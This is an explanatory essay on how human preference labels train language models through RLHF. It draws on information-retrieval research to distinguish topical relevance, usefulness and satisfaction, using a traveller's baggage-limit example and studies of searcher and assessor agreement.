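# Relevance, usefulness and satisfaction: what human preference labels measure

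## How does a person's choice between two answers become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using records of which answers people preferred. It became widely known when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and with only that training it tends to continue a user's text instead of replying to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with a state governor, an executive order and an unrelated encyclopedia entry about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later stages of training, produced the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

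Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. RLHF instead relies on people finding it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves.

### From a prompt to a reward

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Lambert sketches two replies. In the blunt one, the chatbot tells the person to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. In the warm one, it says the panic is normal, proposes one quick practice run, and suggests picking the one or two points the audience should remember. A rater reads both and clicks on the warm one, and the record of that click is a preference label. A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's answer is recorded, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user.

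Some companies show two answers side by side and ask for a choice, sometimes with a "tie" button. Others also ask how much better the winner is. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The training step reduced those eight points to a win or loss, so slight and strong preferences received the same label. Other systems collect a score for each answer, or a thumbs-up, and developers can later build pairs from the scores. The winning answer is labelled "chosen", which means only that it beat the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

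The standard method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers used to teach GPT-3 the general form of a reply. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to one prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what those customers wanted.

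These labels train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The final stage needs no further human labels. The language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

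That last stage needs a brake. The reward model has seen a limited range of answers, and hard optimization can push the language model towards odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the new model's probabilities moved away from those of the model it had started from. What training maximized was roughly

score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start),

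where β sets how expensive it is to drift. A popular later method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly, but it draws on the same labels.

The main evidence that training InstructGPT on preference labels had succeeded came from more preference labels. Raters preferred answers from the largest version to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The team also tested truthfulness and toxicity separately.

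### What the score means

A click is a yes or a no, and a score is a number on a continuous scale. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write *a* for the score of answer A and *b* for the score of answer B. Then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, *a* − *b*. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A, so each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

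Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). If the rater chose the warm reply and the reward model had scored it two points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If the model had instead scored the blunt reply two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction to the score gap is more than seven times as strong. Over many thousands of pairs, any features of the text that correlate with being chosen come to raise the score.

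The formula has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted choice the same, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Even if both answers to a question are useless, one is still chosen, and its score rises relative to the other's.

The formula also contains one score per answer. There is no term in it for who was choosing.

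### Three assumptions

Anyone who runs this pipeline takes on some beliefs about the people clicking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, spell out three of them:

- Each rater has a preference about the answers.
- The rating task captures that preference.
- Where raters disagree, pooling their labels recovers a common signal.

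Any of these assumptions could fail for the panicking speaker. A rater with forty more pairs to get through may have no view on which reply is better but must still choose one. Another may have a view but judge by length because it is quick to see. And some people, the night before a talk, really would rather hear "you'll be fine, go to bed". Averaging their choices with everyone else's gives a figure for the mixture of raters, which may describe few of them.

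Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumptions can hold to varying degrees. They consider the pipeline a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are evaluating, hold views that persist over time, and work in an interface that does not distort those views. They think many ordinary comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts are about judgments that are ambiguous or involve values.

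### Reliability and validity

Social scientists distinguish the construct, which is the quality they want to measure, from the instrument or procedure that produces a number. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the examples of temperature, which a thermometer measures, and mathematical ability, which an exam is one way to measure. With preference labels, the instrument is the rater, the form and the click. The construct is usually called "quality" or "helpfulness", and few people say what that means.

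A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the intended construct. Measures of height can have one property without the other. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that a ruler gives slightly different readings each time because the angle shifts and the marks are coarse, but that if the ruler is unbiased, the errors cancel out and the average of many readings approaches the true height. They contrast this with the heights people report on dating websites, which both men and women overstate, men more often and by more.

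If a man who is 175 cm tall always writes 180 cm, his answer is perfectly reliable but wrong by 5 cm. Asking him a thousand times would not help, because the average would still be 180 cm. Random errors like the ruler's are a problem of reliability, while systematic errors like his are a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to the use of language models as judges.

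A careful rater can also give consistent labels that measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Somebody who always reads it as "informative" will sincerely give the same labels each time they are asked. If the developer wanted to know which answer people could act on, those labels measure the wrong construct. Hiring more raters who share that reading would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

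### How much agreement is 73%?

Reliability is the easier of the two to check, and the usual check is to give two raters the same pairs and count. Say they make the same choice on 73 pairs out of 100. Their raw agreement is 0.73, which sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

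Here kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, suggest that kappa is often easier to interpret by looking at the disagreements. These two raters disagreed on 27 pairs, which is 54% of the 50 disagreements expected by chance.

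Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chooses each side. Chance agreement is 0.50 when both raters choose the left-hand answer half the time. If both chose it 80% of the time, they would be expected to match on 68 of the 100 pairs by chance, and the same 73 matches would give a kappa of only about 0.16.

The contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose labels were not used in training agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high given the difficulty of the task. If chance agreement is 50%, the rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The project's reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, so they matched a rater's choice about as often as another rater did.

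A kappa of 0.46 could arise in very different ways. Perhaps 46 of the 100 pairs had an obvious winner and both raters guessed on the other 54, matching on half of them. Perhaps any rater would pick the better answer 84% of the time on every pair, so two independent raters would agree on 73% of pairs. Or perhaps each rater was entirely consistent, but the two cared about different things on 27 of the pairs. A developer would want to drop the guessed pairs in the first case, collect more labels in the second, and ask what the raters thought the question was in the third. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case applies. Asking the same person about the same pair again would help distinguish them, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

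High agreement would not show that the labels are valid either. If two men each add 5 cm to their height, they agree perfectly about how much taller one is than the other, even though both heights are wrong.

### Where preference labels still count

In 2026 human preference is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, and from rubrics, where another language model marks an answer against explicit criteria. Where answers can be checked, developers may drop human preferences altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model's developers did so in one stage of training because a program could check the answer to every prompt, so they did not need a reward model whose noise might swamp the learning signal.

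No program can confirm that a chatbot gave the right reply to a panicking speaker, and the same is true of much of what people ask. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used automatic verifiers for the training stages on mathematics and a reward model for the stages on chat, which is roughly how training is now divided. According to Lambert, preference tuning helps most with tone, format and the handling of open-ended requests. Ghafouri and colleagues add that preference data remains central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. Some of that evaluation is public. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, and developers treat the results as a benchmark.

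Language models now supply many of the labels that people once supplied, and outsiders do not know what share at the leading companies comes from people. But Lambert reports that those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage that is hard to copy, and that a contract worth about half a million dollars, with labels arriving in weekly batches over six weeks, is considered small.

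The money pays for a large number of clicks like the one on the warm reply. Both replies were about the speaker's problem. The rater may have thought the warm one would better help a nervous person through the next day, or may just have found it nicer to read, and the label is the same in either case. Researchers who evaluate search engines have long distinguished these three qualities, which they call topical relevance, usefulness and satisfaction.

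## What is the difference between relevance, usefulness and satisfaction?

A traveller in Lisbon is flying to Boston tomorrow on an economy ticket, with a suitcase that weighs 25 kg. Her airline carries one bag of up to 23 kg for free and charges $100 for a heavier one. She doesn't know the weight limit or the fee, so she types "baggage limits flights to US" into a search engine.

Suppose she opens another airline's page and finds an accurate, complete table of limits for flights to the US. She can't use it because she isn't flying with that airline.

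Suppose instead she opens her own airline's fee page. It gives the 23 kg limit and the $100 charge, and the small print rules out exceptions. She had hoped for better news and closes the page annoyed, but she then takes three kilos out of the suitcase and pays nothing extra the next morning.

Or she reads on a travel blog that passengers to the US can check 32 kg. Her airline allowed that when the blogger wrote the post years ago, but it no longer does. She goes to bed relieved, then has to pay $100 at the airport because her bag is over the current limit.

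All three pages are topically relevant, which means they are about the subject of the question, whatever the asker's situation. Only the fee page is very useful. Usefulness is how much a text helps a particular person, given what they already know, to do what they are trying to do. The blog post ranks first for satisfaction, which is how pleased a person says they are with an answer or interaction.

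Researchers took about fifty years to pull these ideas apart, mostly by finding fault with the way their colleagues tested search systems.

### Cranfield and the logic of being "about" something

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues compared indexing methods at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. Most search evaluation still follows their design, including TREC, a long-running evaluation series organized by the US standards institute NIST. *A Blueprint of IR Evaluation Integrating Task and User Characteristics* (Jarvelin and Sormunen, 2023) describes the test collection used in this design as a large set of documents, a set of search tasks, and a list of which documents are relevant to each task. Each task has a short title, a description of a sentence or two, and a narrative that makes the relevance criteria more precise. An assessor, who is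 someone other than the searcher, can then read the documents and judge their relevance.

Two scores can be calculated from the list. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a search engine returns ten pages, six of them relevant, from a collection with twelve relevant pages, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.5. Saracevic (2007) traces both scores to a 1955 proposal that called precision "relevance".

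Relevance can mean relevance to a subject or relevance to a user. Brian Vickery separated the two at a 1958 conference, and Mizzaro (1997) dates the modern debate to that conference in *Relevance*, a history that covers about 160 papers. Evaluations in the Cranfield tradition came to use relevance to a subject.

Even that was vague, since nobody had specified what makes a page "about" baggage limits. In 1971 William Cooper tried to settle the matter with logic. In Mizzaro's summary, a sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* if there is some set of premises *M* such that

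- *M* contains *s*,
- *M* entails *r* or entails its opposite, and
- *M* without *s* no longer does so.

A traveller with an economy ticket to the US wants to know whether her 25 kg suitcase travels free. Under the airline's rules, economy passengers to the US get one free bag, and nothing over 23 kg goes free. Together, these facts entail that her suitcase does not travel free. Without the sentence about the limit, the conclusion would not follow, so that sentence is relevant. The year the airline was founded may also be on the page, but it is irrelevant because the conclusion follows without it. A document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence. Jarvelin and Sormunen describe almost the same threshold in ordinary test collections.

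Anyone who can follow the argument can judge logical relevance, at any time, without having met the traveller. But the blogger's sentence is also logically relevant, because a 32 kg limit, together with the traveller's ticket and her 25 kg suitcase, entails that the suitcase travels free. Logical relevance doesn't require a sentence to be true or new to the reader.

### Utility and the searcher's situation

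Cooper himself soon argued for a different measure. *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (Cooper, 1973) proposed that the near-ideal measure of a search system would be how much users thought its output was worth to them, if that could be quantified properly. According to Mizzaro, Cooper thought that this utility depended on accuracy, credibility, recency and other things unrelated to topic. A follow-up, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (Cooper, 1973), suggested measuring it by the number of dollars users would have been willing to pay to use the system.

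An evaluator following this plan would ask the traveller the question after her search. She might answer $0 for the rival airline's page and $30 for the fee page. Only she can give these figures, and only after seeing the results.

The blog post is a problem here because the traveller might well pay more for it than for the fee page on the evening before her flight. Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, objected that Cooper had treated a user's subjective satisfaction as the utility of a search, and argued that improvement in the user's task performance was a much better measure. They also disagreed about recall. Cooper thought that recall by itself was not a meaningful measure of a system, while Soergel argued that it is unimportant or even harmful in many searches but vital in others. The traveller needs one correct page, and ninety more would only slow her down. A lawyer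 checking whether anybody has already patented an invention needs every relevant patent. If the search misses one, the lawyer can't tell from the results and has no reason to feel dissatisfied.

Also in 1973, Patrick Wilson revised Cooper's logical definition to account for the user. Mizzaro explains that Wilson's "situational relevance" depends on the user's situation, goals and existing information, and allows probable reasoning as well as strict deduction. The fee page is situationally relevant to the traveller the first time she reads it. If she had already read it that morning and remembered the figure, it would add nothing. Judging this requires knowing what she wants to do and what she already believes. A travel agent who can see her booking might be able to judge it, but only for this trip and this evening.

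### How many kinds of relevance?

In 1975 Saracevic reviewed the many existing definitions of relevance and found that they shared a pattern with five blanks: relevance is some *measure* of some *relationship* between some *text* and some *need*, as determined by some *judge*. Filling the blanks with "degree", "topical match", "page", "query" and "assessor" gives roughly what Cranfield-style tests measure. Filling them with "estimate", "utility", "page", "information requirement" and "user" gives something close to Cooper's 1973 proposal. In his 2007 review Saracevic reported that almost every definition still fitted the pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula, by contrast, has no term for the judge.

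In 1992 Stephen Harter took the personal side of relevance further. He borrowed from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, in which people look for the greatest cognitive effect for the least effort. For Harter, an information need is the searcher's current state of mind, and each relevant item the searcher finds changes it. *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996) retells Harter's main example, in which he wrote a paragraph describing one of his research interests. Searching with that paragraph missed several documents that he found in other ways and recognized as relevant.

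Similarly, suppose the traveller comes across a page about which foods people may bring into the US and learns that customs officers would confiscate the three kilos of ham in her suitcase. The page has nothing to do with baggage limits, so no assessor would mark it relevant to her query. But she leaves the ham at home, and her suitcase now weighs 22 kg. Only she can judge this psychological relevance, as she reads, and the next page may change her judgment.

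Saracevic thought Harter had built a theory for one end of the range. Some needs are hard to put into words, but others are clear from the start, and "how many kilos?" is about as clear as they come. He also complained that the field had split into two groups that ignored each other. People who built systems ignored users, and those who studied users' situations ignored the systems. His answer was that several kinds of relevance operate at once and influence one another, and that none of them is the only one that counts. He listed five:

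- System relevance is the match that a search engine's algorithm computes between a query and the stored texts.
- Topical relevance concerns what a text is about.
- Cognitive relevance concerns a text's fit with what a person knows, including whether it is new and informative to them.
- Situational relevance, or utility, is a text's value for the problem or decision at hand.
- Motivational or affective relevance concerns a person's goals and intentions, and its criteria include satisfaction, success and accomplishment.

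The last item puts together two things that the traveller's blog post separates. She was satisfied and she did not succeed.

Later writers broadly kept the plural view. Jarvelin and Sormunen cite Pia Borlund's 2003 article among those that treat relevance as having several dimensions and degrees. Borlund is also known for the "simulated work task situation", a short story that gives test subjects a reason to search, such as "You fly to Boston tomorrow and your suitcase feels heavy". Many people can search from the same situation while judging the results for themselves, which makes situational relevance easier to study in a laboratory. In *Interactive Information Retrieval* (2013), Borlund describes research on how users interact with search systems, and how satisfied they are with what they find, as a field distinct from the Cranfield tradition.

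### Usefulness for a task

All these definitions concern the relation between a text and a need. Searching is usually longer than that. People try a query, read a little, change the query and come back. Belkin, Cole and Liu, in *A Model for Evaluation of Interactive Information Retrieval*, a two-page paper of 2009, argued that evaluators should start from the reason people search at all, which is that they have a task and lack some knowledge they need for it. Later that year Cole, Liu, Belkin and colleagues (2009), in *Usefulness as the criterion for evaluation of interactive information retrieval*, worked out the idea at greater length. They ask about usefulness at three levels:

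1. How much did the whole search help the person accomplish the task?
2. How much did each step contribute to that task?
3. How well did the system support each step in reaching its own immediate goal?

Cole and colleagues give the example of a man choosing which hybrid cars to look at in local showrooms. He finds information, learns from it, compares models and decides which dealers to visit. Along the way he adds one model to his list, then crosses it off after reading about another that is better in every respect. Adding the first car looked like progress at the time, and a judgment made then would have recorded it as such. Measured against his final decision, they count it as a step in the wrong direction.

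The traveller's search as a whole was useful if it helped her get to Boston without paying extra. Reading the fee page was the most useful step. The system supported her well if, for example, it suggested adding her airline's name to the query, which brought the fee page to the top.

People judge the relevance of a document's content, but they can judge the usefulness of a document, a suggested query, a sequence of steps or an entire session. Cole and colleagues keep relevance as one measure of usefulness, for cases where it fits. If someone's immediate goal is to collect documents on a topic, a document is useful if it is on that topic. For example, a student writing an essay on how airlines' baggage rules differ would find the rival airline's page useful.

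### Who can judge, and when

| | The question about the traveller | Who can judge | What they must know | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Is this text about baggage limits on flights to the US? | Anyone who understands the question and the text | The question and the text | At any time, even years later |
| Usefulness | How much does this text help her get the suitcase to Boston without paying extra? | The traveller, or someone who knows her situation well | Her ticket, her suitcase, what she already knew, and whether the text is correct | As an estimate when she reads it, and with more confidence after she has acted on it |
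| Satisfaction | How pleased is she with the text? | Only the traveller | Her own reaction | As soon as she has read it, though her answer may change later |
| Task success | Did she check in the suitcase without paying extra? | Anyone who can see the outcome, such as the clerk at the desk | Her goal and what happened | Only after check-in |

Task success means that the person reached their goal, as checked independently of anyone's opinion of the answer. It is close to usefulness but can differ from it. A kind clerk might wave the 25 kg suitcase through, so that the traveller succeeds even though the blog post did not help her. She could also read exactly the fee page she needed and still fail because the airline cancelled the flight. Usefulness is the difference a text made, so estimating it requires asking how she would have managed without the text. Soergel's phrase, *improvement* in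 task performance, implies this comparison.

Satisfaction is much easier to measure than usefulness, because an evaluator can ask about it at the end of a search without finding out anything about the person's ticket or waiting for the flight. Hildreth (2001), in *Accounting for Users' Inflated Assessments of Online Catalog Search Performance and Usefulness*, observes that evaluators often use expressed satisfaction as a measure of utility. As the title suggests, users can overrate their searches.

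### The case for topical relevance

Topical relevance is still the standard in evaluation despite decades of this criticism, and its defenders have good reasons.

Once assessors have marked a test collection, a developer can run all its tasks on a new search engine, compare the results with the assessors' marks and have a score the same afternoon, without involving any searchers. Other teams can repeat the test and get the same score, or change a single component and measure the effect. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, call test collections invaluable for comparing algorithms.

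Studies with real users are more realistic but harder to reuse. Once the traveller has learned that the limit is 23 kg, she can't search for it again as someone who doesn't know. Each new system therefore needs new people, and Balog and Zhai note that many companies and most universities can't afford enough suitable participants. The other option is to give two versions of a live service to different groups of customers. This reaches far more people, but nobody can replay the test later for a system that didn't exist at the time, and real customers suffer if one version is poor.

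The two sides met in Washington on October 23, 2009, at the workshop where Cole and colleagues presented their paper. Voorhees (2009) argued for Cranfield in *I Come Not To Bury Cranfield, but to Praise It*, and *HCIR 2009* (2009), a blogger's account of the workshop, calls the talk a "full-throated defense". The same blog had summarized an earlier talk by Voorhees in *Ellen Voorhees defends Cranfield* (2008). In the blogger's paraphrase, Voorhees agreed that the critics were right to want methods suited to adaptive search, but found them naive about what it would take for such research to give effective results at a bearable cost. The blogger sided with the critics but conceded that they had not yet produced a plausible abstract task that anyone could evaluate efficiently.

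This is a strong defence of topical relevance as a tool for comparing search engines, but it doesn't show that the engine with the higher score helps people more. Balog and Zhai themselves say that test collections are generally not so useful for measuring a system's actual utility, because they leave out so much of the real setting. One result, Jarvelin and Sormunen point out, is that ordinary scores give full credit for repeated information. An engine that returned ten copies of the fee page would have perfect precision. They also warn that developers tend to aim for whatever an evaluation measures.

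### Is usefulness too personal to measure?

An old objection holds that usefulness depends on so much about the individual that nobody can measure it. Mizzaro's history includes several versions. In 1963, Robert Fairthorne argued that once individual users are considered, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view, so he wanted to consider only the words of the document and the request. In 1970, D. J. Foskett called relevance to a request a public matter, which a field can settle by consensus, and relevance to a need a private one. In 1984, David Ellis wrote of a "paradox of relevance", in which relevance becomes less measurable as an evaluator gets closer to the real thing.

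Cooper had anticipated some of this. He admitted that his dollar method was impractical and used it as a standard for choosing among practical substitutes. The evaluator first asks which simplifying assumptions lead from the ideal measure to the substitute, and how believable they are. For example, counting relevant pages is a fair substitute if each further relevant page is worth about as much as the last. That may be roughly true for a student collecting material, but it is clearly false for the traveller, who needs only one good page. Cooper's second check was to run experiments comparing the substitute with something nearer the ideal.

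Soergel's proposal depends much less on the traveller's private feelings about a page, because a receipt shows whether she paid the $100. Cole and colleagues likewise say their framework depends crucially on specifying a task whose accomplishment is measurable. For the car buyer, they suggest asking whether he chose suitable models, how many steps he took and how long he needed.

People's criteria are also less idiosyncratic than Fairthorne's argument implies. Saracevic describes two studies of what users look for when they judge documents. Linda Schamber found ten criteria and Carol Barry found 23, but when they compared their lists, they found them quite similar. Evaluators can write some of these criteria down in advance. Jarvelin and Sormunen propose scoring each document from 0 to 3 on every theme of a task, and separately from 0 to 1 on attributes such as language, age or the expertise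 it requires of a reader. In their scheme, even a highly relevant document may have no usability, and the outdated blog post could be an example. Designing the tasks takes more work, and they rate its cost at three euro signs, against one for a traditional collection.

The objection has most force outside the laboratory, where, as Hienert and Mutschke (2018), in *A Usefulness-based Approach for Measuring the Local and Global Effect*, point out, a system's operators usually don't know what its users are trying to do. They tried to get round this with the logs of a digital library. They treated printing, exporting or bookmarking a record as a sign of success. For a feature that suggests search terms, they then calculated

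global usefulness = uses of the feature followed by a success sign within *n* steps / all uses of the feature.

If people accepted 1,000 suggestions and 300 were soon followed by a bookmark or another sign of success, the figure would be 0.3. One can compare this with the same ratio for searches in general. Hienert and Mutschke caution that the feature may not have caused the bookmark. Another difficulty is that the traveller might have bookmarked the blog post.

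So the objection doesn't rule out measuring usefulness, but it does show that evaluators need an outcome somebody can check and time to wait for it. When they have both, usefulness is no more mysterious than many things that social scientists measure. Otherwise, they rely on what the searcher did or said at the time, which can lead them to rate a misleading page too highly.

### Three answers from a chatbot

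Now suppose the traveller asks a chatbot. She names her airline and ticket, says the suitcase weighs 25 kg, and asks whether that will be all right tomorrow.

A vague answer would be that limits on flights to the US vary by airline, route and class, that 23 kg and 32 kg are both common, and that she should check with her airline. This is all true and on topic, but she still doesn't know which limit applies to her.

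A blunt answer would be that her ticket covers 23 kg, that the suitcase will cost her $100 as it is, and that she should take out at least 2 kg and weigh it again. She was hoping to hear that it would be fine, and instead she would have to unpack at eleven at night.

A breezy answer would tell her not to worry because flights to the US allow 32 kg, and wish her a lovely time in Boston. She would feel much better, but relying on the answer would cost her $100.

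When raters compare these answers two at a time, as they do when giving preference labels, the winner depends on what they are judging. All three answers are equally relevant to the topic. The blunt answer is the most useful, and the vague answer is more useful than the breezy one because it at least does no harm. If the traveller chooses that evening by how pleased she is, she will probably prefer the breezy answer to both of the others. The blunt and breezy answers would then get opposite labels depending on whether the rater judged usefulness or satisfaction. The traveller will probably reverse her own label if she chooses again after paying at the check-in desk.

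## How far do the three come apart when they are measured in search?

The traveller example is invented, so it can make relevance, usefulness and satisfaction differ by any amount. In ordinary searches they go together more often, because a page on the right subject usually gives some help, and people who get help are usually pleased.

Researchers measure the strength of these links by giving people search tasks in a laboratory, recording which results they click, and collecting ratings of those pages from the searchers and from other people. Then they calculate correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation in one rating that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter.

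### Searchers and outside assessors

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2016) studied 29 searchers and 12 tasks in *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* The searchers rated how useful the pages they clicked were and how satisfied they felt. Outside assessors judged the relevance of the same pages, much as TREC assessors would. The correlation between the assessors' relevance ratings and the searchers' usefulness ratings was 0.33, so relevance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in usefulness.

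*Understanding and Predicting Usefulness Judgment in Web Search* (2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, summed up the earlier result by calling topical relevance necessary but not sufficient for usefulness. Pages that helped people were generally on topic, but many on-topic pages didn't help.

The assessors also rated usefulness, with more information about the search. This gave three sets of labels. The researchers used each set to compute the same metric, which scores a search from the labels of the pages the searcher clicked, and checked how closely the scores tracked the searchers' satisfaction.

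| Who labelled the pages | What they judged | Correlation of the metric with the searcher's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Relevance | 0.50 |
| Outside assessors | Usefulness | 0.52 |
| The searchers | Usefulness | 0.72 |

Asking the assessors a better question was worth 0.02. Asking a different person was worth another 0.20.

Mao and colleagues concluded that assessors can label usefulness if they get enough context. These correlations support that only weakly, since assessors' usefulness labels predicted satisfaction hardly better than assessors' relevance labels did. But the 0.72 correlation for the searchers' own labels is probably inflated, because the same person rated both usefulness and satisfaction, and someone who has had a good session may rate everything higher.

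### When the searcher answers both questions

The 0.33 is a flawed measure of the distance between relevance and usefulness because both the question and the person answering it changed. In *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, Jiang, He and Allan (2017) removed the difference in who answered by having the searchers judge both relevance and usefulness.

Twenty-eight students at two American universities each did four search tasks, with ten minutes per task, using a stripped-down page of Google results. Each time they came back from a page, they had to rate how much useful information they had got from it, from 1 to 7, before continuing. After the ten minutes, they reopened every page they had visited and spent at least 30 seconds on each. They then rated how much useful information the page provided for the task, and its topical relevance on a four-level scale from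 TREC. The data cover 112 sessions and 727 clicked results.

In this second round, relevance and usefulness correlated at 0.83. Jiang and colleagues infer that the low figure in the 2016 experiment may mostly reflect the difference between searchers and outside assessors, rather than the difference between judging relevance and judging usefulness. Scholer, Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern when people rated answers to their own questions on usefulness and twelve other aspects. Relevance, correctness and completeness all correlated considerably with usefulness.

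The 0.83 may be too high, because someone who answers two similar questions about a page in one sitting is likely to give matching answers. The usefulness ratings that the students gave *during* the search correlated with their later relevance ratings at 0.63. That is high, given that the students' two usefulness ratings of the same page, made minutes apart, correlated at only 0.72. Both 0.83 and 0.63 are well above 0.33, but the two experiments used different people and tasks, so the difference between the correlations does not isolate the effect of the judge.

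Which question the searcher answers still matters, but much more for some outcomes than for others. At the end of each session, the students rated their satisfaction and how well they had achieved the task's goal. Jiang and colleagues then tested how well different page ratings explained these session ratings. They used adjusted R-squared, the share of the variation between sessions that a statistical model explains, with a deduction for each extra variable.

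| Page ratings in the model | Satisfaction | Self-rated success |
|---|---|---|
| None, only background information such as age, familiarity with the topic and number of queries | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Usefulness, rated after the session | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Usefulness, rated during the session | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Adding relevance ratings to background information raises the figure for satisfaction by 0.11, and adding usefulness ratings from the same sitting instead raises it by 0.13. For success, meaning whether people felt they had done what they came to do, the gains are 0.07 for relevance and 0.25 for usefulness. An evaluator who chose labels by how well they predict satisfaction would therefore see little reason to collect usefulness ratings, and would lose most of the information that page ratings can give about success.

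Nobody checked whether the students had actually succeeded, which may help explain one of the study's results. Jiang and colleagues built a fuller model that also included how new, understandable and trustworthy the pages were and how much effort they took. Trustworthiness had no significant effect on any of the six ratings that students gave their sessions. The researchers suspect that Google's top results are mostly reliable, so trustworthiness would have varied too little to affect the ratings much. But a student who believed a wrong page would also have reported success. In *Understanding Ephemeral State of Relevance*, a companion paper on the same 28 students, Jiang, He and colleagues warn that people may not be able to judge the credibility of information correctly during a search.

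### The same gap in preference labels

A contractor who compares two answers to a stranger's question is in the same position as the outside assessors. The developer can write "choose the more helpful answer" on the form, but judging by the 2016 figures, the wording may make very little difference. An outsider judging usefulness has to guess what the person who asked already knew and was trying to do.

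The most important lesson of search research for preference labels is that who judged made more difference in the experiments than which quality they were asked to judge. Arguments about whether raters should judge relevance or usefulness, helpfulness or quality, assume that raters could judge any of these if the instructions were clear. But contractors all lack the same facts about the person they are judging for, so agreement between them wouldn't reveal the problem.

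The gap may be smaller with chatbots, because prompts can contain more detail than search queries, which are often three or four words long. The traveller told the chatbot her airline, her ticket and the weight of her suitcase, so a rater who reads her prompt knows much more than an assessor who reads "baggage limits flights to US". The extra detail should help most when the person writing the prompt knows which facts matter. But the assessors in the 2016 study also had extra context when they rated usefulness, and it did little to improve how well their ratings predicted satisfaction.

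The obvious remedy is to let users label the answers they receive, as companies do with thumbs-up buttons. The labels then come from the right people, but they may still measure satisfaction rather than usefulness, because a user who has just read an answer can most easily report being pleased with it.

### What the searcher knows

The 2017 follow-up by Mao and colleagues gives a better idea of what outsiders miss. It used data from 28 students who answered questions such as which cancer treatments are most common. While they searched, an eye-tracker recorded where they looked, and a menu let them rate how useful each page was. The students visited 1,383 pages and left 65% of them at the default rating, "not useful at all", so some of those pages may never have been rated.

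The overlap between a page's words and the query's words had almost no correlation with usefulness (0.06). Overlap with the answer the student eventually wrote correlated with usefulness at 0.34, or 0.41 when the researchers counted only the words the student had looked at. Part of the reason must be that people write their answers from the pages they found useful. Still, an assessor who has only the query and the page doesn't know what the student wrote or looked at.

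Usefulness ratings also tended to be lower the more pages a student had already visited (a correlation of −0.21) and the more useful those pages had been in total. The most useful pages were moderately similar to what the student had already read. Pages unlike anything read earlier were probably off the subject, and pages very similar to an earlier one repeated it. These findings support Patrick Wilson's point about situational relevance. An assessor who judges pages one at a time doesn't know what the searcher has already read.

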